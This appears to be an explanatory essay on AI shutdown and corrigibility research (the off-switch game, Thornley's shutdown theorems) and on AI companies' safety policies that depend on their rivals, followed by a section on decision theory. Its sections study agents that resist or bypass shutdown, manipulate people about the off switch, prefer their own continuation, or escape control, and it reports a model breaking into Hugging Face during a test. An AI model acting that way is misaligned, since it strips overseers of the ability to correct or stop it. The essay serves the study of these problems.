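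Neth accepts that a robot with reasonable initial beliefs is behaving sensibly here, since it has good reason to think the user will like the hotel. But the off-switch game was meant to keep people safe without having to specify their preferences correctly, and specifying the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences is presumably just as hard. A robot with strange beliefs might permanently turn the sky orange while stopping climate change, confident that people wouldn't mind.

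The incentive to bypass the human can be small. In the hotel example, with a 2% chance of a misleading answer, asking is worth 39.68 and acting at once is worth 40, so a penalty of 0.33 for acting without permission would be enough to make the assistant ask. But the penalty needed grows with the stakes and with the robot's confidence, so the designer would still have to know roughly what the robot believed.

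Neth also questions whether advanced AI agents would value learning at all. Some alternatives to expected utility theory give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or use ranges of probabilities as the maxmin rule does, and agents that follow them sometimes prefer to avoid free information. An agent that isn't certain it will update correctly may also avoid it, because it might draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Exact conditionalisation is too hard to compute in general, so a realistic agent should have some doubt that it will update correctly. Neth concludes that anyone who wants to prove that AI agents will defer must choose between strong assumptions, which may not apply to real systems, and weaker ones, which cover more systems but prove little.

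### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?*, dropped this assumption and found that a robot with exactly the human's goals may do better not to wait, even if the human is perfectly rational.

In their main example, a robot has some code for deleting files on the human's computer. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

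| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always waits, the human doesn't know which code it has. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so the human refuses it, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so the human allows it. This policy is worth (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, the policy is worth (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The robot gives up the human's judgement about legacy code, where a mistake loses only 1, to gain the 3 that the human would otherwise have refused.

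If the robot could tell the human which code it had, waiting would be worth 2, because the human would always decide correctly. Garber and colleagues prove that no policy does better than always waiting when the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, or has observed nothing that would add to what the human knows. If the human knows nothing that would add to what the robot knows, the robot never needs to wait.

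The robot should sometimes defer less when the human knows more. In a version of the example with three operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot should always wait if the human can see only the first digit. If the human sees the full version number, the robot should wait when the code is of one kind but not the other. This is because waiting also gives the human information. When the robot asks about only one kind of code, the human can infer from the question which kind it is, and a human who knows the full version number can make better use of that clue.

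Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which giving the robot one more possible message changes its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. A designer who gives the robot a limited way to explain itself might therefore make it wait for the human less often.

These results assume that the robot and human share the same payoffs, understand the game, and play it only once, and that asking the human doesn't lower the payoffs. Under these assumptions, the robot bypasses the human only when doing so serves the human better on average. Bypassing the human becomes a problem if the payoffs leave out something people care about, such as keeping control, and Garber and colleagues point out that simple payoffs often can't capture everything people want. It is also unclear how often real tasks resemble their examples.

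### More than one robot

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, extended the off-switch game to two agents that can each act or ask a human to choose for them. They assumed the human picks the better of the available actions with a fixed probability *p*, rather than playing strategically.

In one version, one agent defends a computer network against another, and only the defender can ask a human for help. The human sees the attacker's move before giving advice. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to choose either of two entrances, and the defender can guard only one. Guessing succeeds half the time, so the defender should ask if asking would succeed more often than that. More generally, Dable-Heath and colleagues find that a defender who is sure the human is rational and on its side has reason to ask as long as it is uncertain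 about the relevant payoffs. A human who answers at random gives it no positive reason to ask, and one who always picks the worse action gives it a reason not to.

When both agents can ask the human, and each has one best action whatever the other does, a more rational human makes both more willing to ask. But the agents may suspect that their interests conflict, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each player's best action depends entirely on what the other does. Dable-Heath and colleagues found cases of this kind in which an agent asked less often as the human became more rational.

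### Robots with other goals

All these robots were trying to do what people want, or at least had a payoff that a human adviser could help them increase. A robot with some other goal may see the off switch as only an obstacle. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether such an agent could be useful without preventing people from pressing a shutdown button or trying to get them to press it, and proves three theorems that show why this is hard.

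The first concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. It assumes that:

- the agent's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available
- its preferences are transitive, so that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C
- it thinks at least one step ahead
- it prefers a higher chance of whichever outcome it prefers
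- it doesn't mind shifting probability between prospects it considers equally good
- it has no objection to tampering with the button as such.

If this agent would rather keep running, it will try to prevent the human from pressing the off switch, and if it would rather shut down, it will try to get the human to press it.

This theorem does not apply to the robot in the off-switch game, because it also assumes that tampering changes only the chance of a press. In the off-switch game, tampering also changes the average value of an act that goes ahead. For a robot that wants what the human wants, an unpressed button is evidence that the act is good, and disabling the switch removes that evidence. When *U* ranges from −1 to 2 and the human never makes a mistake, an act that goes ahead is worth 1 on average if the robot left the switch alone, but only 0.5 if it disabled the switch.

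An agent with other goals might still be safe if it didn't care whether anyone pressed the button. Thornley's second theorem suggests that a useful agent will usually care. It keeps the first two assumptions in the list and adds completeness: for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or regards them as exactly equally good. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might discover from 0 to 5 of them in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. If it considers a short life with 3 facts exactly as good as a long life with 3, it must prefer a long life with 4 facts to a short life with 3. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent between the two lives in at most 6 of those pairs.

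Tampering usually takes time and effort, which might be enough to deter the agent. The third theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more to control the button, though an agent with no patience at all would be of little use. The theorem again assumes completeness and the first two conditions, and also that the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when it shuts down. Suppose a fact-finding agent would give up 50 facts now to discover 101 at the next step. If it is indifferent between shutting down right after finding 50 facts and sitting idle for one more step first, it would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown and discover the 101.

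To avoid these conclusions, a designer has to build an agent that violates at least one of the assumptions. The obvious approach is to train it to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that anyone could currently verify that the training had worked. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods its trainers had thought of, such as blocking access to the button, and still talk people out of pressing it. Its dislike of tampering might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large reward.

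Thornley is exploring whether to give up completeness instead. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between a short life and a long one without regarding them as equally good, so adding a few facts to one of them need not make the agent prefer it. Such an agent could prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length and still have no reason to give anything up for a longer life. The theorems don't settle whether training can produce a useful agent with these preferences.

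## AI companies whose safety rules depend on their rivals' safeguards

A robot that doesn't resist being switched off would take time and money to develop, and the companies that could develop it are competing with each other. Several have written safety policies with weaker requirements if their rivals are careless. The boiler operator raised the pressure believing that a valve would prevent the harm, whereas a company that relaxes its safeguards because a rival has none believes that the harm will happen whatever the company does. Either belief implies that taking the risk adds little harm, and either can be wrong.

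### What the companies have written

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks that list dangerous abilities an AI model might have and the safeguards each ability would require. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, examined these frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) and found that at least six referred to marginal risk relative to rivals, which is the risk a model adds to that already posed by competitors' models.

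OpenAI adopted the most explicit clause in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its safeguards in an area if another developer has a system with "High" or "Critical" capability there and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm this and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to show that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause and other parts of the new framework.

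The clause may not last. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). An unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and the company's upcoming Astra model seemed close to the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, covers the safeguards the company uses from training to release, including isolated test environments and monitoring.

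Google DeepMind set a vaguer condition. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it did not say how it would respond to what they did. It removed that sentence in September but kept a narrower provision, which allows it to protect a model less strictly against theft if publicly available models have similar capabilities and weaker security.

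Meta built the comparison into its "critical" risk threshold, which a Meta model reaches only if some catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, this definition has an odd result when two companies each release a model that could help someone build the same weapon. Neither model is critical, because the scenario could still occur with the other one. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

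They describe a similar problem in law. Suppose a worker has jobs at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two of them is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some courts still hold all the owners liable.

### Anthropic's three commitments

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 as version 3.0 and added an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The table gives the terms in version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current in December.

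| What Anthropic has to find | What it must then do |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, and delay until it does |
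| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for no more effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

OpenAI's clause allows it to relax its precautions if a rival is careless, while Anthropic promised to do more if its rivals are careful or far behind. Under both policies, more care by rivals leads to more care by the company, so precautions are strategic complements.

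The table has no row for a competitor that is close behind and has weak safeguards, or safeguards that Anthropic can't assess. In that case, the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay. The second row requires evidence about all the relevant competitors, so one careless or secretive company is enough to remove that duty. However, Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Some of its other plans don't depend on rivals, such as keeping its current protections against helping people make chemical and biological weapons.

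A model counts as "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research, or for Anthropic to expect such a doubling. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not reached the threshold, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. If Anthropic expects to build a highly capable model very soon, it meets the first half of the first row, and its duty to delay depends on how close it thinks its competitors are.

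### Was the earlier promise unconditional?

In the introduction to its current policy, Anthropic describes the old one as a commitment to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever its rivals did. The summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) supports this description, since the company promised there not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* likewise describes the first version, from 2023, as a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place.

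But each version had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it greatly widened the exception. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own, because the extra risk would be small. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

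So the promise was never strictly unconditional, and for its last 16 months the exception covered much the same situation as OpenAI's clause. But the 2026 rewrite changed what happens when nobody knows how careful a rival is. Under the old policy, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only if it had grounds for thinking a rival was dangerous, so uncertainty left them in place. Under the new one, it has a duty to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or clear evidence that they are far behind. The burden of proof shifted to the case for delay, as it had for Thiokol's engineers the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

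### Does a careless rival make your own safeguards matter less?

The answer depends on how the harm comes about.

Suppose a company's weak safeguards carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, strong ones would carry none, and the company's risk is independent of its rival's. If the rival is perfectly safe, weak safeguards add 10 percentage points to the total risk. If the rival carries a 20% risk, the total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, so weak safeguards add 8 points. The rival's risk reduces the value of the company's strong safeguards by only a fifth, for the same reason that an airline still gains from screening its own bags when its partner doesn't. The added risk becomes negligible only if the rival is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe anyway.

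This may understate the danger if the catastrophe involves AI systems escaping human control. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped systems might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

Terrorists who want help with a weapon need only the least protected model that is good enough. If a rival already offers a capable model with weak protections, a second one may add almost no risk. But this holds only if attackers know about the rival's model and can easily switch to it. Suppose attackers succeed 20% of the time with an unprotected model, and 30% of them would never find or manage to use the rival's. Attacks then succeed 14% of the time if the company's own model is well protected, and 20% if the company drops its protections. The argument also assumes that two models are no more useful to an attacker than one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely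 because models have different strengths.

**Some harms grow with use.** Suppose weaker safeguards would lead a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice to one user in a million. A company with 100 million users would then cause 100 extra cases, however many its rivals cause. Keeping the stronger safeguards would prevent those cases, but the benefit could be lost if they drove people to something worse. If 50 million users found them so irritating that they left for a rival that harms two users in a million, the rival would cause 100 extra cases and there would be no net benefit.

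| Kind of harm | Added beside a safe rival | Added beside a rival carrying 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent catastrophes | 10 points | 8 points |
| Attackers always find the weakest model | 10 points | 0 |
| Harm grows with use | The full amount | The full amount |

The same framework can cover more than one of these cases. OpenAI's clause applies to biological and chemical weapons and to hacking, where attackers can often choose their model. It also applies to AI that improves itself, which the first row seems to describe better. In that row, the requirement to stay more protective than the rival does little good. If the rival carried a 20% risk, a company carrying 19% would meet the requirement while adding about 15 percentage points to the total risk. The real protection comes from the other requirement, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, and that depends on OpenAI's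 own judgement.

### How a company could misjudge its rivals

A company can use such a clause correctly only if its rival's model is as capable as it thinks, the rival's safeguards are weaker than its own, and lowering its own would add little risk. Williams and colleagues argue that each of these conditions is hard to establish. Companies may exaggerate what their models can do, keep some of their safeguards secret, and use different methods that work equally well.

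Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

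Suppose lowering its safeguards would save a company 1 unit and add no risk if its picture of the rival is right, but add an expected harm of 20 units if that picture is wrong. The company should lower them only if it is more than 95% sure the picture is right. If it is 90% sure of each of the three judgements, and they are independent, it is only 73% sure that all three are correct. Even if the errors always occur together, it can't be more than 90% sure. A company under pressure to release a product also has a reason to err on all three in favour of lowering its safeguards.

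Standards could erode even if each company keeps to its rule. Williams and colleagues describe how this could happen suddenly, when one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow, or gradually, as many small increases in risk accumulate. If ten companies each accept adding an independent 1% risk, the total risk is nearly 10%.

Misjudging a rival's safeguards makes this worse. Two companies might each promise to be 2% more protective than the other, on some common scale, and have no other standard. If they judged each other accurately, their safeguards would slowly improve. But if each underestimated the other's safeguards by 5%, every revision would leave a company's own safeguards about 3% below the other's actual level. After ten revisions by each, safeguards would have fallen to about 53% of their original level, while each company believed it had been the more careful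 one throughout.

Anthropic's current policy offers some protection against this. If the company judges that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish what it knows about competitors and how this affected its decision. If the argument plays a major role, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must all approve the decision. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little marginal risk. These commitments should make gradual erosion easier for outsiders to notice, but they don't limit how far total risk can rise.

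### The case against holding back alone

Anthropic's reason for the rewrite was that if one developer stopped to work on safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence others' behavior. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

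The argument is that a pause could raise the total risk, which is a much stronger claim than that it would achieve little. In the example of independent catastrophes, the total risk is 28% if both companies continue. If the careful company stops, its own 10% disappears and only the rival's risk remains. Stopping therefore increases the total risk only if it raises the rival's risk from 20% to more than 28%. That could happen if the careful company's research was making the rival safer, or if the rival used its new lead to take greater risks. But a rival with no one close behind might also feel able to slow down. The company judging whether its pause would increase the risk has a large financial interest in the answer.

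Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can also prompt others to improve their practices. He says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become more interested in it. If this effect is strong, it weakens the case for matching a careless rival. In the example, strong safeguards reduce the total risk by 8 percentage points if the rival ignores them, but by 18 on average if there is an even chance that the rival copies them and eliminates its own 20% risk. Amodei's evidence is his own recruiting experience, and it concerns practices that attract staff, which may not include long delays.

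Amodei still rejects a complete halt to AI development because he thinks authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are large, and AI can be built safely. But he favours slowing down, and he announced with the essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. OpenAI had paused some of its training for about two weeks that August. Evidently companies will sometimes hold back without proof that their rivals are doing the same. But these pauses are much smaller steps than the long halt Anthropic's argument is about, since a company can keep developing models without releasing them.

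### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Their model gives a reason to doubt that companies would make better decisions if they knew more about each other.

Each team in the model has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Suppose there are two teams, and each values its own safe victory at 1 and anything else at 0.

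If both teams know both capabilities, the team behind will cut its safety to zero if that gives it a chance of winning, so the leader keeps its own safety level no higher than its lead. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and there is a 70% chance of disaster. If the teams know nothing about either capability, cutting corners is less attractive. If each capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, a team that reduces its safety from 1 to 0.9 while the other stays at 1 raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55%. But its chance of winning safely falls from 50% to 49%, so both teams choose full safety. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of half that capability.

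The resulting chance of disaster is:

| What each team knows | Capabilities from 0 to 2 | Capabilities from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 0% | 50% |
| Its own | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 67% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. In the right-hand column, all of the increase comes from teams learning about their own capabilities. They also found that more teams, and more hostility between them, can make the race more dangerous. Among other things, the model leaves out the possibility that a team stops to see what the other does.

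Anthropic's first commitment resembles the leader's behaviour in this model, since Anthropic promises to use a clear lead for safety, but only while it has one. If better information showed that a rival was close, this duty would end.

Verifying safety levels, as distinct from capabilities, could let the two teams hold each other to a safety level of 1. The more capable team would then win without a disaster. Before they know who is ahead, both teams should want this agreement, because it gives each a 50% chance of winning safely, the best odds both can have at once. Once they know, the team behind expects to gain nothing either way, so it has no reason to sign. The agreement would therefore be easier to reach early.

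### One game or several?

People often describe the competition between AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer (2026) shows in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this is true only for some levels and kinds of risk. He considers two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design successively better ones. Starting is worth 1 to the player who starts, but causes expected damage of *r* to both players.

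In one version the damage adds up, so if both players start, each suffers 2*r*. Starting changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, whatever the other does. In the other version, recursive self-improvement is either always disastrous or never, and nobody knows which, so once one player has started, the second adds no damage by starting too.

| *r* | Damage adds up | Damage doesn't add up |
|---|---|---|
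| 0.25 | Both start and gain 0.5 each | Both start and gain 0.75 each |
| 0.75 | Both start and lose 0.5 each | Both start and gain 0.25 each |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Both start and lose 0.5 each, or neither starts |

Only the middle case in the first column is a prisoner's dilemma. The last case in the second column is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates too. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't, but if one neighbour's candles will burn the house down anyway, the other may as well enjoy some. He thinks people might end up in this absurd position out of habit, after years of lighting candles too small to start a fire.

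In the stag hunt, a player who thinks the other will start with probability *g* should also start if

*g* > 1 − 1/*r*

This has the same form as the boiler operator's threshold, but it depends on how likely the rival is to start instead of on the relief valve. When *r* is 1.5, a player should start if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to start. When *r* is 10, that likelihood has to be at least 90%.

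Conitzer expects the truth to lie between his two versions. Suppose the second player to start adds a fraction *a* of the damage done by the first. If the rival has already started, joining in is worthwhile only if *ar* is less than 1. The second start must then add less than two-thirds as much damage as the first when *r* = 1.5, less than a tenth when *r* = 10, and less than a hundredth when *r* = 100. The greater the danger, the harder it is to justify going ahead on the grounds that a rival will do it anyway. Someone who believes the technology could be catastrophic can use this argument only if they also believe that a second attempt would add almost no risk.

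Verification helps most in the stag hunt. A player who can see that the other has not started, and would find out in time if it did, has no reason to start. In the prisoner's dilemma, proof of the other's restraint doesn't give a player a reason to hold back, because each player does better by starting, whatever the other does. The players would need an agreement with penalties, and verification would help detect breaches. When the damage adds up and *r* is above 1, neither player needs to know anything about the other.

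That assumes both players agree about *r*. If the damage adds up and one company thinks *r* is 0.25 while the other thinks it is 1.5, the first will start and the second won't, and evidence about each other's conduct won't change this. They need better evidence about the danger. Conitzer doubts that anyone understands the risks of recursive self-improvement well enough to call it safe. The value of *r* also depends on whose losses a company counts, and would be far higher if the company included the harm to everyone else.

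### Inspectors inside the companies

Amodei wants legislation that would require AI companies to host independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also calls for slowing development through collective action, and wants governments to change companies' incentives and help with monitoring.

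Evaluators working inside every leading company could supply much of the evidence that the competitor clauses require. Confirming that a rival's safeguards were strong would activate Anthropic's second commitment, and finding that they were stronger than OpenAI believed would keep OpenAI from relaxing its own by mistake. But evaluators might also confirm that a rival's safeguards were weak, which would make it easier for OpenAI to justify lowering its own under its 2025 clause.

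In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the race is safest when teams are sure of each other's precautions but unsure who is ahead. An evaluator could try to achieve this by reporting whether a company had met an agreed safety standard without revealing how capable its models were. The standard would have to be the same for every company, because if it rose with a model's capabilities, the reports would show who was ahead.

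## Agents who reason alike: when your choice is evidence about the other's

AI companies learn about their rivals from inspectors, public statements and guesswork. Two agents that run on the same AI model have another source of evidence, because each can observe its own reasoning. If one notices it is about to take a risk, it has some reason to think the other is about to take it too. Philosophers have argued since 1969 about whether such evidence should affect a decision that can't influence the other agent.

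Suppose two agents built alike each decide whether to run a risky experiment, and they can't communicate. An agent that runs it alone gains 2. If both run it, the experiments interfere and each agent loses 10. An agent that refrains gets 0 whatever the other does. Each agent's safeguard is therefore the other's restraint. If an agent believes with a fixed probability *q* that the other will run, running is worth

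2(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 2 − 12*q*

and is the better choice if *q* is below 1/6.

But *q* may not be fixed. Suppose the other runs with probability 0.9 if you run, and with probability 0.02 if you refrain. Three approaches then give three answers:

| Approach | What you should do | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential decision theory | Refrain | 0, against −8.8 for running |
| Causal decision theory | Deliberate until *q* is 1/6; either act is then acceptable | 0 for both acts |
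| One policy for both agents | Run with probability 1/12, using a private random device | About 0.08 |

### Newcomb's problem

An evidential decision theorist treats your running as evidence that the other will probably run too, so running is worth 2 − 12 × 0.9 = −8.8. On this view, even a much weaker link would be enough reason to refrain, as long as the other runs more than one time in six when you do. A causal decision theorist objects that your running wouldn't cause the other to run.

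The classic test of the two theories is a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) introduced it to philosophers. A being offers you two boxes, and as far as you know, it has never wrongly predicted your choices. An open box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the being predicted that you would take only the closed box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. The being has already made its prediction, and the contents can't change.

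Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) works out the evidential calculation for a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, while taking both is worth $11,000. Taking only the closed box has the higher average as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

The causal calculation starts with *x*, your probability that the million is already in the closed box. Taking that box alone is worth $1,000,000*x*. Taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *x* is. A friend who could see inside the closed box would want you to take both, whether it was full or empty.

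People who take one box reply that they usually end up rich, while people who take both usually don't. *Newcomb University* quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's version, in which one-boxing will enrich us as surely as water will wet us. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper answered this in 1978. They argued that if a predictor richly rewards people for being irrational, irrational people will get rich, but getting rich doesn't make them rational. A two-boxer who finds the closed box empty still gets $1,000, and would have got nothing by taking only that box.

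Evidential decision theory has its own problem when a common cause produces the correlation. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a certain gene makes people both fond of smoking and prone to cancer. The theory seems to imply that a smoker should stop, because not smoking would be evidence of lacking the gene, even though stopping wouldn't prevent cancer. David Lewis called this an irrational policy of managing the news. Ellery Eells proposed a solution in 1982. If the gene leads people to smoke by making them want to, a smoker who notices the desire already has evidence of the gene, and lighting a cigarette adds nothing to it. But this doesn't remove the correlation between two agents that share their whole process of deliberation, since neither knows the result until it has finished deciding.

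Nozick wrote that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they divided almost evenly over what it was. Philosophers still disagree. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* from 2020, its latest survey, 39% of the 1,071 who answered favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Most of the rest gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or didn't know the problem well enough. Among the 48 decision theorists, 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. Decision theorists know the arguments best, but people who find causal decision theory convincing may also be more likely to specialise in the subject.

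### Prisoners and predictors

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis argued that people face Newcomb's problem whenever they are in a prisoner's dilemma with someone like themselves. In his version, each of two separated prisoners can take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1 million if and only if the other leaves it. Taking the $1,000 makes a prisoner $1,000 better off whatever the other does, but if both take it, neither gets the million. The other prisoner has the same role as the predictor in Newcomb's problem. If the two think alike, one prisoner's decision to leave the $1,000 is evidence that the other will leave it too, and therefore that the first will receive the million, but Lewis still thought it rational to take the $1,000.

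José Luis Bermúdez objected that a prisoner who is certain that both will choose alike is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, because two of the four outcomes have become impossible. *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes 2013) defends Lewis against this objection. Even without that defense, the objection has little force when the correlation is 0.9, because all four outcomes are still possible.

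The risky experiment is harder for causal decision theory than either of these problems. Taking the extra $1,000 is better whatever the prediction was, but running the experiment is better only if the other agent refrains. So a causal decision theorist needs a value for *q*, which depends on what they expect themselves to do.

### When a choice counts against itself

Gibbard and Harper discussed a story with this difficulty. A man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him the next day. He flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting, because Death works from an appointment book that reliably predicts where people will be. Whichever city the man expects to choose, he has reason to think he would be safe in the other, so neither choice is stable.

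In the experiment, let *r* be your probability that you will run. Your overall probability that the other will run is then

*q* = 0.9*r* + 0.02(1 − *r*) = 0.02 + 0.88*r*

and causal decision theory values running at 2 − 12*q*:

| Your probability of running (*r*) | The other's probability of running (*q*) | Causal value of running |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | +1.76 |
| 5% | 6.4% | +1.23 |
| 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 |
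| 50% | 46% | −3.52 |
| 100% | 90% | −8.80 |

An agent that is sure it will refrain expects the other to refrain too, so it sees a good opportunity to run. As it becomes more inclined to run, it becomes more confident that the other will also run, and the opportunity disappears.

The philosopher Andy Egan used a similar case in 2007 as a counterexample to causal decision theory. Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would like a world without psychopaths, but would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose the payoffs match the experiment's, so that pressing is worth 2 if Paul isn't a psychopath and −10 if he is. If he initially thinks there is a 5% chance that he is one, pressing has a causal value of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. Causal decision theory therefore seems to recommend pressing, which Egan thought was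 plainly wrong.

Frank Arntzenius (2008) and James Joyce (2012) replied that Paul shouldn't act on the 5% before taking into account his growing inclination to press, which is evidence about what kind of person he is. He will become more suspicious of himself until the probability reaches 1/6, when pressing and refraining are equally good. Arntzenius thought a rational agent would settle on a mixed decision that gives each act some probability. On Joyce's account, Paul may pick either act once his beliefs have settled.

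This saves causal decision theory from recommending that Paul press the button, but it still permits him to. An evidential decision theorist thinks that running the experiment, which has the same structure, is a serious mistake, with an expected value of −8.8. Suppose many pairs of agents deliberate to *r* = 1/6 and their choices stay correlated as described. Those that run lose 8.8 on average and those that refrain get 0, so the average loss across all the agents is about 1.47. Agents that follow evidential decision theory lose nothing. The causal theorist can again answer, with Gibbard and Harper, that doing badly in a situation that punishes a rational choice doesn't show that the choice was irrational.

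Ahmed pressed the criticism in *Dicing with Death* (2014). Suppose, with invented numbers, that Death predicts people's deliberate choices 90% of the time but can't predict a coin toss, and that surviving is worth 100. A man has a 10% chance of surviving if he chooses a city himself and a 50% chance if he tosses a coin, so he should be willing to pay 1 for a coin. But a causal decision theorist who has come to think Death equally likely to be in either city values each city at 50 and the coin, after its price, at 49, so he refuses to buy it. Ahmed concluded that causal decision theory is false, since it is obviously better to hide from someone who can't predict where you will hide. A defender can consistently reply that Death is already on the way to one of the cities and the coin won't divert him, but that seems a poor reason to give up a 50% chance of survival for a 10% one.

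Egan wanted a theory that recommends taking both boxes and not pressing the button. In an earlier paper, *Push the Button* (2012), Ahmed argued that no one with transitive preferences can accept such a theory.

### Can you predict a choice you are still making?

Both sides assign probabilities to the agent's own choice. The evidential theorist's 0.9 is the probability that both agents run divided by the probability that you run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi that someone who is deciding freely should not consider any belief about what they will decide. If they are right, there is no probability that you run to divide by, so the 0.9 can't be calculated.

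Betting helps explain the objection. We can often measure how strongly people believe something by the odds at which they would bet on it. But someone who bets that they will run the experiment can win by running it, so the odds they accept reflect what they intend to do rather than what they would otherwise have expected.

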